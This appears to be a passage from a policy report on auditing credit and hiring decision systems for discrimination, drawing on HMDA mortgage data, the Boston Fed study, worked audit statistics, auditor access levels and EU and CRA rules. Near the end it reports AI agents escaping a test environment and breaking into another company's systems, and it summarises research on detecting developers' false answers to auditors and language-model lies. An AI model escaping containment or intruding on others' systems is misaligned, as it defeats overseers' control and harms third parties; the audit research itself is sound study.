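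Lenders approved 97 per cent of minority applicants with unblemished files. But fewer than one applicant in five had such a file, and lenders had to decide which flaws to overlook in the rest. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders overlooked flaws more readily for white applicants. This kind of discrimination is very hard to find by reading files, because almost every refused applicant has some defect that justifies the refusal. In Boston, the refused minority applicants even had weaker finances, on the whole, than the refused white applicants, so an examiner who read one bank's refusals would probably have found nothing wrong.

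The researchers tested several explanations other than discrimination. Controlling for the possibility that minority applicants went to stricter lenders made almost no difference to the effect of race. The effect appeared both among the few large lenders that received half of the minority applications and among the many small ones that received the rest. It grew when the researchers controlled for each of more than 500 census tracts separately.

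The study covered only what happened after someone applied, so it could not detect families whom loan officers had talked out of applying. It also could not detect coaching, where an officer shows a white applicant how to present debts or explain a late payment. Coaching makes the applicant's file look stronger, and the equation treats that strength as a legitimate reason for approval.

### The arguments over Boston

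Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied to their critics in 1995. The most persistent objection was that if lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black borrowers they approved should default less often than white borrowers. Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer pointed out in 1993 that foreclosure rates in Boston's white and minority neighbourhoods were similar, and the economist Gary Becker made much the same argument. Tootell answered them that year.

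A lender can discriminate against Black applicants even when the Black borrowers it approves have a higher average risk of default than its white borrowers, because the average doesn't show how it treats borderline applicants. For example, a lender might have 100 white applicants, of whom 80 have a 1 per cent risk of default and 20 a 4 per cent risk. It approves them all, and their average risk is 1.6 per cent. Of its 100 Black applicants, 30 have a 1 per cent risk, 50 a 3 per cent risk and 20 a 4 per cent risk. It discriminates by refusing the last 20, since it approved white applicants with the same risk. The Black borrowers it approves still have an average risk of 2.25 per cent.

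The foreclosure figures were also the wrong ones to use, because they described neighbourhoods in the city of Boston rather than the people in the study. More than half of the minority applicants were trying to buy in mostly white areas.

The complaint that the study left something out is harder to dismiss, because nobody can prove that a list of factors is complete. Browne and Tootell answered that most of the supposedly missing factors were either in the study's appendix or represented by something in the equation. The equation also had limited success in predicting individual decisions. It classified 89 per cent of applications correctly, but lenders refused only 14.5 per cent, so guessing "approved" every time would have been right 85.5 per cent of the time. The equation was much better at predicting refusal rates for groups. Among applicants with the heaviest debts, lenders refused 38.8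 per cent and the equation predicted 32.3 per cent. An equation that used only the fields then in HMDA predicted 16.2 per cent.

Other economists argued that a mortgage is a negotiation. If a loan officer persuades an applicant to find a bigger deposit, its size is partly the lender's doing. The point is sound, but such help could as easily hide discrimination as exaggerate it, depending on which applicants received it.

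Critics also alleged errors in the data. The Boston researchers had relied on what the lenders sent without seeing their files, and one suburban bank had recorded 51 white applicants as Hispanic. Browne and Tootell maintained that most of the alleged errors were not errors and that the real ones did not affect the result. The Boston Fed had released a version of the data in 1993 so that others could check it. The dispute continued into 1996, when The Wilson Quarterly's *Race and Real Estate* described the Boston researchers firing back at one critic, David Horne of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

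### Where the estimate stands now

Lending in Boston in 1990 is a poor guide to lending today, because software now makes many of the judgements loan officers used to make. The best recent work uses the credit scores and automated underwriting results that lenders have reported since 2018. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo found that such measures of risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. They concluded that risks they could not observe accounted for at least some of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points.

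Unequal treatment in lending decisions now seems to account for at most one or two percentage points of the gap, compared with about eight in the Boston study. Some of the fall may be real, since automated underwriting gives loan officers less room to overlook flaws in some applications but not others, and some may reflect better data. The newer estimate also depends more on credit scores being fair and, like the Boston estimate, leaves out people who never applied.

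### One lender's figures, worked through

An auditor will usually have one lender's records rather than a national file. In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from white people and 400 from Black people in a year.

| Credit | White applicants | Refused | Black applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 40 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) |
| Weak | 200 | 60 (30%) | 240 | 88 (36.7%) |
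| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 400 | 96 (24%) |

The lender refuses Black applicants 2.4 times as often as white ones, but it passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The rule treats an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Auditors often use this ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. The lender approves 76% of Black applicants and 90% of white ones, so its ratio is 76 ÷ 90, or 0.84.

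The refusal ratio and the four-fifths rule disagree because most applicants are approved. When approval rates are 76 and 90 per cent, the first group is refused 2.4 times as often as the second, but its approval rate is still 84 per cent of the second group's. The Boston sample, with a refusal ratio of 2.7, would also have narrowly passed the four-fifths rule, at 0.802. The rule is stricter where few people succeed. An employer that hires 5 per cent of male applicants and 3 per cent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, although the gap is only two percentage points.

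The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. In 1991 Security Pacific, a California bank, reported that it refused 31 per cent of Black applicants and 14 per cent of white ones. Wells Fargo reported 53 and 32 per cent. Security Pacific looks worse on the refusal ratio, at 2.2 against 1.7, but Wells Fargo looks worse on the adverse impact ratio, at 0.69 against 0.80. (Security Pacific's executives suspected that other banks were counting incomplete applications as refusals, which would make both comparisons unreliable.)

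Different measures of a gap can also show opposite trends. American Banker's *Fed reports little change in loan bias* called it a marginal improvement when the national ratio of Black to white refusal rates fell from 2.35 in 1990 to 2.17 in 1991. But lenders refused more people of every race in 1991, and the difference between the Black and white refusal rates grew from 19.5 percentage points to 20.3. An audit law should therefore require disclosure of how many people in each group applied and how many succeeded, so that anyone can calculate both measures.

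To see how much of the example's 14-point gap comes from credit, the auditor can apply the white refusal rates to the Black applicants. The lender would then refuse 5 per cent of the 160 strong applicants and 30 per cent of the 240 weak ones, which is 80 people, or 20 per cent of the total. The difference in credit accounts for 10 of the 14 points, and the other 4 come from 16 extra refusals among Black applicants with weak credit.

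Those 16 refusals might be chance. Among weak files the gap is 6.7 points, and its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by luck from year to year, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.367 × 0.633 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in Black applicants' favour to about 15 points against them, so one year of records from one lender cannot rule out chance. If four lenders of this size used the same software and had the same results, the standard error on their combined files would fall to about 2.2 points, and chance would become an unlikely explanation. Auditors of AI decision systems therefore have good reason to pool records from a vendor's customers. The Boston study likewise found a pattern across 131 lenders that could not have been detected from the records of most of them alone.

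Mistakes in the credit column could also create a false gap. Suppose the lender refuses 5 per cent of applicants with strong credit and 30 per cent of those with weak credit, regardless of race, but its records wrongly list a fifth of the weak applicants as strong. A larger share of the Black applicants have weak credit, so a larger share of those listed as strong are really weak. The auditor would find refusal rates of about 11 per cent for "strong" Black applicants and 6 per cent for "strong" white ones. She should check a sample of the records against the original documents before accusing the lender of discrimination.

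### When the credit score is the problem

The credit rating that the calculation above treats as a neutral fact about the applicant may itself be biased. Munnell and colleagues faced an early version of this problem with private mortgage insurance, which buyers with small deposits needed. An applicant whom the insurer refused had almost no chance of a loan, so the researchers included the insurer's decision in their equation to avoid blaming lenders for it. But this meant that any discrimination by insurers would count as a legitimate reason for refusal. When they repeated the analysis without the insurer's decision, the effect of race hardly changed. An auditor can likewise run an analysis with and without any score that someone else supplied.

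Credit scores raise the problem on a much larger scale. Suppose 100 Black renters and 100 white homeowners are equally likely to repay a loan. The score includes mortgage payments but not rent, so most of the renters score about 620 and most of the owners about 680. A lender with a cut-off of 650 refuses nearly all the renters. An auditor who compares Black and white applicants with the same score finds no difference in treatment, because the lender treats equal scores equally. Her comparison misses the unfairness in the score itself because it controls for the score.

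To test a credit score, an auditor would have to compare it with whether borrowers later repaid. If Black borrowers who scored 620 repay as reliably as white borrowers who scored 680, the score underrates the Black borrowers. But a lender with a cut-off of 650 has few borrowers at 620, so the auditor may need data from a lender with a lower cut-off.

Past repayment data can also mislead. One institution interviewed by Black and colleagues compared its model's predictions with the historical default rates of Black and white borrowers, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap. This is a reasonable check on accuracy, but if the lender used to charge Black borrowers higher rates, some of them will have defaulted because of the higher payments, and a model that reproduces the resulting gap will pass.

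### Running the software again

Investigators could not re-run a loan officer's decisions. The closest they could come was to send matched testers, but that is slow, and no two testers are exactly alike. An auditor can re-run software, which lets her establish much more from one lender's records. In the worked example, she could not tell whether 16 extra refusals were due to chance. If software made those decisions, she can resubmit all 240 weak files from Black applicants with a single change, such as replacing each postcode with one from a comparable white area. If 16 refusals turn into approvals, the postcode accounts for the whole gap among weak files. The standard error no longer matters for that question, because she is observing the rule directly instead of inferring it from a sample.

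If changing an applicant's postcode changes the decision, the auditor must still ask whether the postcode is a legitimate guide to the lender's losses. If the decision stays the same, the model may still be using what the postcode reveals, because modern models use many inputs, and an applicant's employer, shops and phone contract can together reveal much the same thing. It is better to change related inputs together, though the auditor must avoid creating impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the job.

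Lenders do a simpler version of this before they use a model. Black and colleagues report that compliance teams review each input, and that some sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists, forbidding the red ones and investigating the yellow ones as possible proxies for race. Reviewing inputs separately can catch an obvious proxy but can miss one formed by a combination of individually harmless inputs.

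### Looking for a fairer model that works as well

The second thing software permits is a search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a system that does the job about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Nobody in 1975 could build a thousand slightly different loan officers and compare them. A data scientist can train a thousand slightly different models on the same records. The result might look like this, where each model approves the same number of people:

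| Model | Defaulters it identifies, out of 1,000 | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| In use now | 700 | 0.78 |
| Alternative A | 696 | 0.86 |
| Alternative B | 640 | 0.93 |

Alternative A narrows the gap a good deal and misses only four more defaulters. Whether the lender has to consider it depends on how much accuracy a model can lose and still count as performing "about as well". If the tolerance is 1 per cent, A qualifies. If there is no tolerance, the lender can keep its present model and report that it searched and found no qualifying alternative.

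In practice, firms often accept almost no loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. According to the people Black and colleagues interviewed, business managers usually make the final decision, and there is no official threshold they must follow. One interviewee described modellers whose current model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separated defaulters from other borrowers, and who would not accept an alternative that scored 0.49. Yet the same interviewee pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before they retrain it. If a deployer tolerates a 2.5 per cent decline before retraining a model, a law could let the auditor apply the same tolerance to fairer alternatives.

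The search for a fairer model also has to be thorough. Most of the interviewees said their firms removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the gap had narrowed. This worked tolerably well for small models, but in a large one the remaining inputs can substitute for the one removed, and one engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer worked. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. An auditor should ask how many candidates a firm tried and how they differed. The auditor should also test the chosen model on new applicants, because some of the apparent fairness of the fairest model among thousands will be due to luck.

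Many lenders avoid the most effective methods, which use applicants' race when building the model, because they fear this would itself be disparate treatment. An audit law that requires a search should specify whether developers may use race this way. Otherwise, cautious firms will probably keep using the weaker methods.

Even in a thorough search, an alternative model gets no credit for accepting good borrowers whom the present model refuses, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and tracking their payments. It would lose money on some of these loans, but the auditor could then compare the models on applicants whom the present model would have refused.

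## Deciding who sees the data and who does the audit

An auditor can re-run a lender's software, or check its scores against later repayments, only if someone gives her the software and the records. HMDA is a more useful precedent for access to records than for access to software. The Act never gave outsiders access to lenders' systems, but Congress and regulators widened access to the records several times, and each time new people used them.

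### From the branch office to the download page

In 1976 each lender kept its own statement at an office in every metropolitan area where it lent, and could charge for copies. Nobody kept all the statements in one place, so Cleveland's groups had to visit 35 main offices on the first day. A saver could easily look up her own bank, but comparing banks took an organisation with volunteers.

In 1980 Congress told the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal bank regulators coordinate their work, to pool the figures. FFIEC put every lender's statement in a central depository in each metropolitan area, usually a library. It also added up all lenders' loans in each census tract, so readers could see whether a lender that avoided a neighbourhood was unusual or whether hardly any lenders made loans there. Fishbein and Essene describe a "torrent" of redlining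 research in the 1980s, mostly by community groups and the academics who helped them. Computerised data arrived late in the decade and let researchers use more advanced statistics.

The FFIEC first published application-level records in October 1991. It removed only the application number and the dates of the application and the decision, according to the CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019). Newspapers used the file to report on individual lenders. A 1992 law then made each lender release its own records as early as 31 March of the following year, so a group preparing to meet a particular bank could get that bank's records months before the national file came out.

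The national file was harder to use. FFIEC (1999) announced 24.7 million records for 1998, available on magnetic tape, on CD-ROM or from its website. FFIEC's *HMDA Data Order Form* (2002) listed the tape at $250 and the CD-ROM at $10. Almost anyone could afford the data, but no ordinary spreadsheet of the time could open a file that size, so people without statistical software still depended on the printed tables.

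Anyone can download the 2025 records of about 4,768 lenders, separately or in one combined file, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. FFIEC (2026) also offers an online tool for filtering the national data, so a resident can look up one lender's refusals in one tract. Fishbein and Essene worried that adding fields for specialists would shrink the audience for the data, and a good filtering tool at least partly addresses that concern.

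### What the public file leaves out

A mortgage record with no name on it can still identify the borrower, because the deed at the county office gives the borrower's name, the lender and the amount. Anyone who matches the two learns the borrower's income. Federal Reserve researchers found in 2005 that over 90 per cent of the records in a year's file were unique, meaning that the lender had made only one loan of that amount in that tract. The CFPB also cites a 2017 paper by Anthony Yezer, who chose a tract where he thought matching would be relatively hard and still identified 72 per cent of the borrowers who had loans from the same lender.

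The CFPB reads the law as requiring it to alter the data wherever the risk to applicants' privacy outweighs the benefit of publication. Since the 2018 data, it has treated the fields as follows:

| Treatment | Fields |
|---|---|
| Published as reported | Census tract, income, outcome, standard reasons for refusal |
| Published less precisely | Loan amount and property value (to the nearest $10,000 band), age, debt ratios below 36 per cent or from 50 per cent up |
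| Withheld | Credit score, result of automated underwriting, property address, loan officer's number, application number and dates |

Lenders wanted more privacy than this. One proposed replacing the census tract with a general description, such as "low-income". The CFPB refused, because nobody could then compare a lender's record across neighbourhoods in the same county. Another lender argued that any chance of criminal use should rule out publication. Consumer groups replied that application-level records had been public for decades without evidence that anyone had used them to harm a borrower. The CFPB added that refused applicants are harder to identify than borrowers, since no public record lists failed applications.

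The fields withheld from the public include credit scores and automated underwriting results, the two that matter most in an argument about discrimination. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used them to explain most of the racial gap in refusals, and nobody can repeat their study from the public file. A lender can still tell a neighbourhood group that the people it refused were poor risks, and the group can only partly check this, though a regulator can check it properly. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it means the public has to trust the regulator to check the lenders' claims.

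### Four levels of access to a decision system

An auditor of an AI decision system might get anything from a page of totals to the model itself. The levels of access below let an auditor answer different questions.

| Access | Question the auditor can answer | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries: how many people in each group applied and succeeded | Is there a gap? | Whether the groups differed in ways that matter to the decision |
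| Outcome records: one line for each applicant, with score and result | Does the gap remain among similar applicants? Do the scores predict what happened later? | Which input to the software produced the gap |
| Queries: the right to submit applications and see the results | Would a different postcode have changed the decision? | Whether the firm is letting her query the system it really uses |
| Inspection: the model, its code and its training data | Where did the gap come from, and would a fairer model work as well? | What staff did with the scores |

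The higher levels don't replace the lower ones. An auditor who has the model's code but no applicant records cannot calculate how many women the model rejected.

Summary statistics can be enough for a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in 2021 examined a system for detecting childcare benefits fraud. The Institute had only counts of the system's right and wrong predictions for each group, but these served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

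Investigators have usually struggled to get anything more detailed. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get individual records for COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers studying a tool for deciding whom to detain in immigration cases needed court orders. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net could not query the family benefit fund's fraud model, so in 2023 it built a copy from what it knew of the design and tested it on invented families. Public bodies used all of these systems. Outsiders can't get a private employer's files through a public records request, so without a law they have even less information to work with.

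### How poor data mislead an auditor

A deployer can limit access without refusing it outright by handing over a small sample, leaving out some columns, or supplying artificial records in place of real ones. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much harm each does.

The researchers built two models. One predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and measured its racial gap on the rest, across 100 random splits. Then they damaged the audit records in one way at a time and checked whether an auditor would still reach the same conclusion. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also created versions with large ones.

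A small sample could show a gap in the wrong direction. When the parole model had a real gap of 7 percentage points against Black people, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the other direction, as did 25 per cent of samples of 500. This was very unlikely to happen with a large gap, but an auditor with a small sample could still badly misjudge its size.

Missing columns caused errors when the auditor had to run incomplete applications through the model. Removing two or three of the health model's less important inputs made its estimate unreliable. Where the real gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller, which is the error a deployer would prefer. An auditor who lacks a full list of the model's inputs won't know that anything is missing.

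Synthetic data gave the worst results. To protect privacy, a program replaces the real records with records of imaginary people that have similar statistics. The researchers tried four such programs. Data from one of them, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment however large the real gap was, and data from the other three showed only part of the gap. In the versions with large gaps, fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates from any of the four programs fell within the range that the real data gave.

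The programs were general-purpose, and a generator designed to preserve the gap between groups might do better, but someone would need the real data to check. The finding also matters in practice because both Deloitte, a consultancy, and Algorithm Audit, which did the first outside audit of the Dutch student-grant rule, present synthetic data as a usable tool for audits.

The best protection for privacy was a table of totals with random noise added. The technique, differential privacy, adds a small random number to each count so that readers can't work out whether any one person is in the data. An employer that hired 60 women and rejected 940 might publish 62 and 938. With samples above 5,000, the simulated audits still worked when the noise typically shifted each count by about 20 people. With 1,000 people, the shift had to be closer to two. An employer with 20 applicants could not use the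 method on its own data alone, since a shift of two could double its apparent hiring rate, but a vendor could publish combined totals for all its customers.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that totals with added noise are suitable for public release and that auditors should also get real individual records. An audit law could adopt this division and bar deployers from substituting synthetic data for the real records when an auditor is measuring a gap.

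### How much access is enough

Arguments about audits tend to focus on whether the auditor may see inside the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether more queries or more computing power could make up for not having that access.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the size of the probe, the number of queries it could make, and its level of access to the target model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. At higher levels it also received the raw score behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between the input and the score. They ran each combination 64 times.

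| Task | Systems audited | What helped most | What helped least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small models | More queries (error down by 4 to 10 points with larger probes) and a larger probe (2 to 10 points) | Seeing inside the model (1 to 3 points) |
| Detect a developer's false answers to the auditor | 1,500 small models | Seeing inside the model | A larger probe |
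| Detect lies by a language model | 4 large language models | Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output | Seeing deeper layers, or using a larger probe |

The result for group gaps is expected, because a gap is just the difference between two averages of the model's answers. The auditor's problem is getting enough answers, and the probes had at most 100 queries, far too few for a real audit. If an auditor simply compared 50 answers from each group, the standard error could be as high as 10 percentage points, enough to hide the 7-point gap in the parole example. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 10,000 queries. A law that grants "access to query the system" should therefore specify how many queries.

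The second task tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest firm. The developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different application, chosen to look plausible. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its average score rose by 0.08 with access to the model's raw score, and by about another 0.11 with access to all the hidden layers, reaching about 0.7. That is too weak to justify accusing a firm over a single answer, but it could raise suspicion over many.

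An auditor with a decision log can do a simpler check by resubmitting a few hundred past applications and seeing whether the system gives the scores in the log. A firm that shows auditors a model cleaned up for the audit would then have to explain any differences in the scores or falsify the log as well.

The lie-detection task matters for applicants mainly where a chatbot interviews or advises them. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view inside the model, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one hidden layer, so a little access made up for having much less data. But probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A certificate based on such a test would give little assurance about lies the auditor had not thought of.

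Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their exact figures apply elsewhere. The models in the first two tasks had five inputs each and were trained on invented data, while a commercial credit model may have hundreds of inputs. Drafters can still use the finding that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. If the audit is only meant to establish whether a system has a gap, the law can require the vendor to allow many queries without requiring it to share its code.

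### Who appoints the auditor, and who pays

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) compares the three groups that now audit AI systems: a firm's own staff, auditors the firm hires, and outsiders who investigate without asking the firm's permission.

A firm's own staff can see everything, and the firm needn't worry about losing trade secrets to them. In 2015 an internal review at Amazon stopped a CV-screening system that discriminated against women. But nobody outside the company set the test or could check the result. The public heard about it only three years later, from a Reuters report.

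Firms also have a reason to avoid audits. Cathy O'Neil, who founded an auditing company, said she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the firm could not fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". That fear has some basis. In 2021 the advertising company OpenX faced civil penalties under a children's privacy law, and its own human reviewers had given it the "actual knowledge" that the penalties required. This is a strong argument for making audits compulsory, since a voluntary system puts firms that investigate themselves at a disadvantage.

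Investigators who work without a firm's invitation don't have to please a client, but the firm can shut them out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying their data collection broke its terms of service. Even when a firm doesn't interfere, these investigators can only guess at the data and the model behind what they see.

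Hired auditors get better access, but a firm that dislikes their report can hire someone else next year. Farley and Lansang cite criticism that HireVue, which sells hiring software, released only selected findings from an already limited audit. They want the government to require audits by professionals who follow established standards under public oversight, much as financial auditors do.

Even with oversight, an auditor would have an incentive to be hired again. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors from a licensed list and charging the deployer a fee fixed in advance. Auditors would need enough time to understand each system, so a term of several years that the deployer could not cut short would work better than a new auditor every year.

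Independence also means that auditors should not check their own work. Farley and Lansang imagine an auditor who finds that an insurer's software relies on outdated accident data, designs a plan to fix it and introduces new controls. Later audits then monitor compliance. If the same auditor does those audits, she has a reason to find that her plan worked. A law could let auditors explain what is wrong but leave the repair to someone else.

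None of this helps if the firm can choose the standard. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* distinguishes an audit, which tests a firm against outside standards, from an assessment, which tests it against its own goals. American regulators often require a privacy assessment when they settle a case. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against it several times over its services during the same period. For AI decision systems, the regulator should at least set the groups to compare, the period, the measures and the stage at which someone counts as an applicant, since a deployer can change the result by choosing any of these.

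An auditor's right to publish findings matters as much as the right to inspect the system. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and its auditors published 89 highly critical pages in July 2020. The company's chief operating officer replied that Facebook would not make "every change they call for". The German Marshall Fund fairly treats the episode as a failure because nothing obliged Facebook to act. But the public did at least learn what the auditors thought, which cannot happen when auditors may report only to the client.

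AI developers also admit outside assessors on their own terms. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Some developers have also begun to use embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with much more access. These arrangements cover developers' models and safety practices, not decisions about applicants, so a rejected tenant would learn nothing about her score from them. But a deployer negotiating its own audit could ask for the same limits, so a law should specify in advance which limits are allowed.

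### Professional auditors or open data

Anyone may analyze HMDA data and publish the results without the lender's permission, and HMDA has never required analysts to be licensed. The strongest evidence for this approach is that regulators kept refusal rates by race to themselves until the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* printed them in 1989. The newspaper had an incomplete dataset, but it did more to change the law than officials who had held better data for years.

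Open data also let people correct one another's mistakes and ask questions that the official standard omits. The Boston study became more credible because critics could examine a version of its data and argue about it, whereas outsiders can't scrutinize a single auditor's confidential report this way.

But someone has to look inside the model, and a neighbourhood group usually can't. A licensed auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator can withdraw her licence if she breaks it or passes a bad system. She can also protect a firm from a false accusation. Fishbein and Essene accept that unfair conclusions drawn from HMDA data have damaged some lenders' reputations. An auditor with the full file could have told those lenders' critics what the public data left out.

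The sensible course is to publish totals for everyone and give auditors access to records and systems. Firms object that either kind of access could expose trade secrets, compromise privacy and help people game the systems.

The trade-secret objection to disclosing totals is weak, because a competitor can't rebuild a hiring model from the number of women it rejected. The objection to allowing queries is stronger. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used query access alone to work out features of a commercial model and to extract its training data. If a fairness audit needs 10,000 queries, the vendor has some reason to worry about who is sending them. That is a reason to require a named auditor with a legal duty of secrecy and to log her queries, but not to refuse her access, since financial auditors routinely see equally sensitive material.

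Privacy is a more serious problem for job applications than for mortgages in one respect. A hiring record might include a person's last three employers and the dates she worked for each, which is often enough to identify her from an online profile even if she didn't get the job. The CFPB's reassurance that nobody keeps a public list of failed mortgage applicants would not help her much. Individual hiring records should probably never be public, even in the blurred form that HMDA uses. Auditors could analyze them in a secure system and take away only the results.

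The objection about gaming is that people who know how a system works will change their answers to suit it. It is strongest for systems that look for cheating. A student who knew the Dutch grant rule could have lowered her risk score by claiming an address farther from her parents. The Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of another fraud-detection system, SyRI, and Zaccour and colleagues note that gaming is a common justification for such secrecy. But an auditor can inspect a rule without publishing it. The grant rule disadvantaged students with a non-European background for eleven years, and a confidential audit in the first year could have found this without helping anyone cheat.

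For credit and hiring, gaming is often harmless or even useful. If applicants learn that a lender's model penalises large card balances and pay theirs off, they become better risks. A CV tool that rewards a particular phrase gets worse once all applicants learn to add it, but a tool so easy to fool was already a poor measure of applicants.

### How the EU's Digital Services Act divides the work

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, gives professional auditors and outside researchers a right to data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

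Article 37 requires each of these companies to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to pay for it. The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor all relevant data and publish the findings. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a good reason not to upset the client.

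Article 40 covers researchers, who apply to a national regulator. The regulator vets them and sends the request to the platform, so the platform does not choose who studies it. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data. Zaccour and colleagues consider this shift in the burden of proof one of the law's main strengths, because a platform can't refuse simply by citing its commercial interests. They add that the data available under the Act can include a model's training data and source code.

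The law is vaguer about the form the data should take. Platforms should anonymise personal data, or at least remove names and other direct identifiers, unless this would make the research impossible. Somebody has to decide when it would, and in 2025 there was still no detailed guidance. Edelson, Graef and Lancieri have suggested synthetic data as one way for platforms to meet their duties under EU law. Judging by the simulations, a platform that took this advice could comply and still hide a large gap between groups. The regulator who vets the researchers could also decide what form the data should take, after hearing what they need to measure.

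Most AI decision systems fall outside these articles. LinkedIn is large enough to count as a very large platform, but an employer's CV-ranking tool or a landlord's screening service is not a platform in this sense. A version of Article 40 for hiring and housing would work better if researchers sent their requests to the vendors of these tools. No regulator could vet separate requests to thousands of landlords, and one landlord would rarely have records on enough applicants to show whether the screening score treats two groups differently.

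## Public pressure and merger challenges as a means of enforcement

HMDA does not forbid any lending practice, and Fishbein and Essene note that it does not authorise private lawsuits. A bank could report that it had made no loans in a neighbourhood and still comply. Groups that had a bank's figures needed another way to hold it to account for a poor record, and the most useful one came from the CRA, which Congress passed two years after HMDA.

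### Embarrassed lenders and informed savers

Congress had hoped that savers would reward banks that lent locally, and it expected lenders to lend more in redlined neighbourhoods to avoid embarrassment. There is some evidence that embarrassment influenced lenders. Fishbein and Essene report that the refusal rates published in 1991 shocked many people in the mortgage industry, and that many lenders then reviewed their lending criteria and improved their staff training.

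There is little evidence that savers moved their money. In McKinney and Pap's Cleveland study, only about seven of 800 residents had used a lender's statement. Deposit insurance protected ordinary savers wherever their bank lent, so changing banks was a matter of principle. Large depositors had more influence. Neighbourhood groups in the 1970s asked cities to deposit public funds only with lenders that served them, and at least one city, Chicago, made disclosure a condition of holding its deposits.

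Publicity is likely to be even weaker against AI decision systems. Mortgage applicants know which bank turned them down, but few rejected tenants could name the company that scored them. Rejected job applicants can't pressure an employer by threatening to go elsewhere, because it has already turned them down.

### What the CRA requires of a bank

The CRA applies to banks and savings associations with federally insured deposits, but not to independent mortgage companies. The regulators that enforce it include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered ones. The OCC and FDIC's *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2026), a proposal to change the rules, also explains the existing ones, which date mostly from 1995.

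A regulator must assess how well each bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, "consistent with the safe and sound operation" of the bank. This duty concerns income and place, not race, though examiners also consider evidence of illegal discrimination. The bank marks out an assessment area, which must include the census tracts around its offices, branches and deposit-taking cash machines. Examiners mostly look at what the bank does in that area.

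For a large bank, lending generally counts for half of the examination result, and investments and services for a quarter each. Examiners judge a small bank mainly on lending, including how much it lends relative to its deposits and what share of its loans are in the assessment area. These measures resemble the comparison of deposits and loans that campaigners failed to get into HMDA in 1975, but they cover the whole bank rather than each neighbourhood.

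The regulator then gives the bank one of four ratings: outstanding, satisfactory, needs to improve, or substantial noncompliance. The rating matters most when the bank applies to merge, or to open or move a branch. The regulator must consider the bank's record and may refuse the application or attach conditions. The Federal Reserve's *CRA and the Applications Process* describes the latest evaluation as "often controlling". Members of the public can also comment on the application, so a neighbourhood group can object at this point. But if the group waits for a merger before it complains, the examiners may already have given the bank a good rating.

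### From HMDA data to a lending agreement

HMDA data were often a group's main statistical evidence in merger challenges. Chicago groups also used the data between mergers. Pogge, in *The Impact of HMDA on Credit Availability in Chicago Neighborhoods*, called lending figures by census tract "an invaluable tool" for monitoring lenders, planning reinvestment and talking with banks about their performance.

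A group challenging a merger can use the data to arrive at a sum of money. Suppose a bank applies to buy a competitor, and a local coalition looks up the bank's lending record in the county for the past year.

| Where the house is | Applications | Loans | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and moderate-income tracts | 90 | 60 | 67% |
| Rest of the county | 2,425 | 1,940 | 80% |

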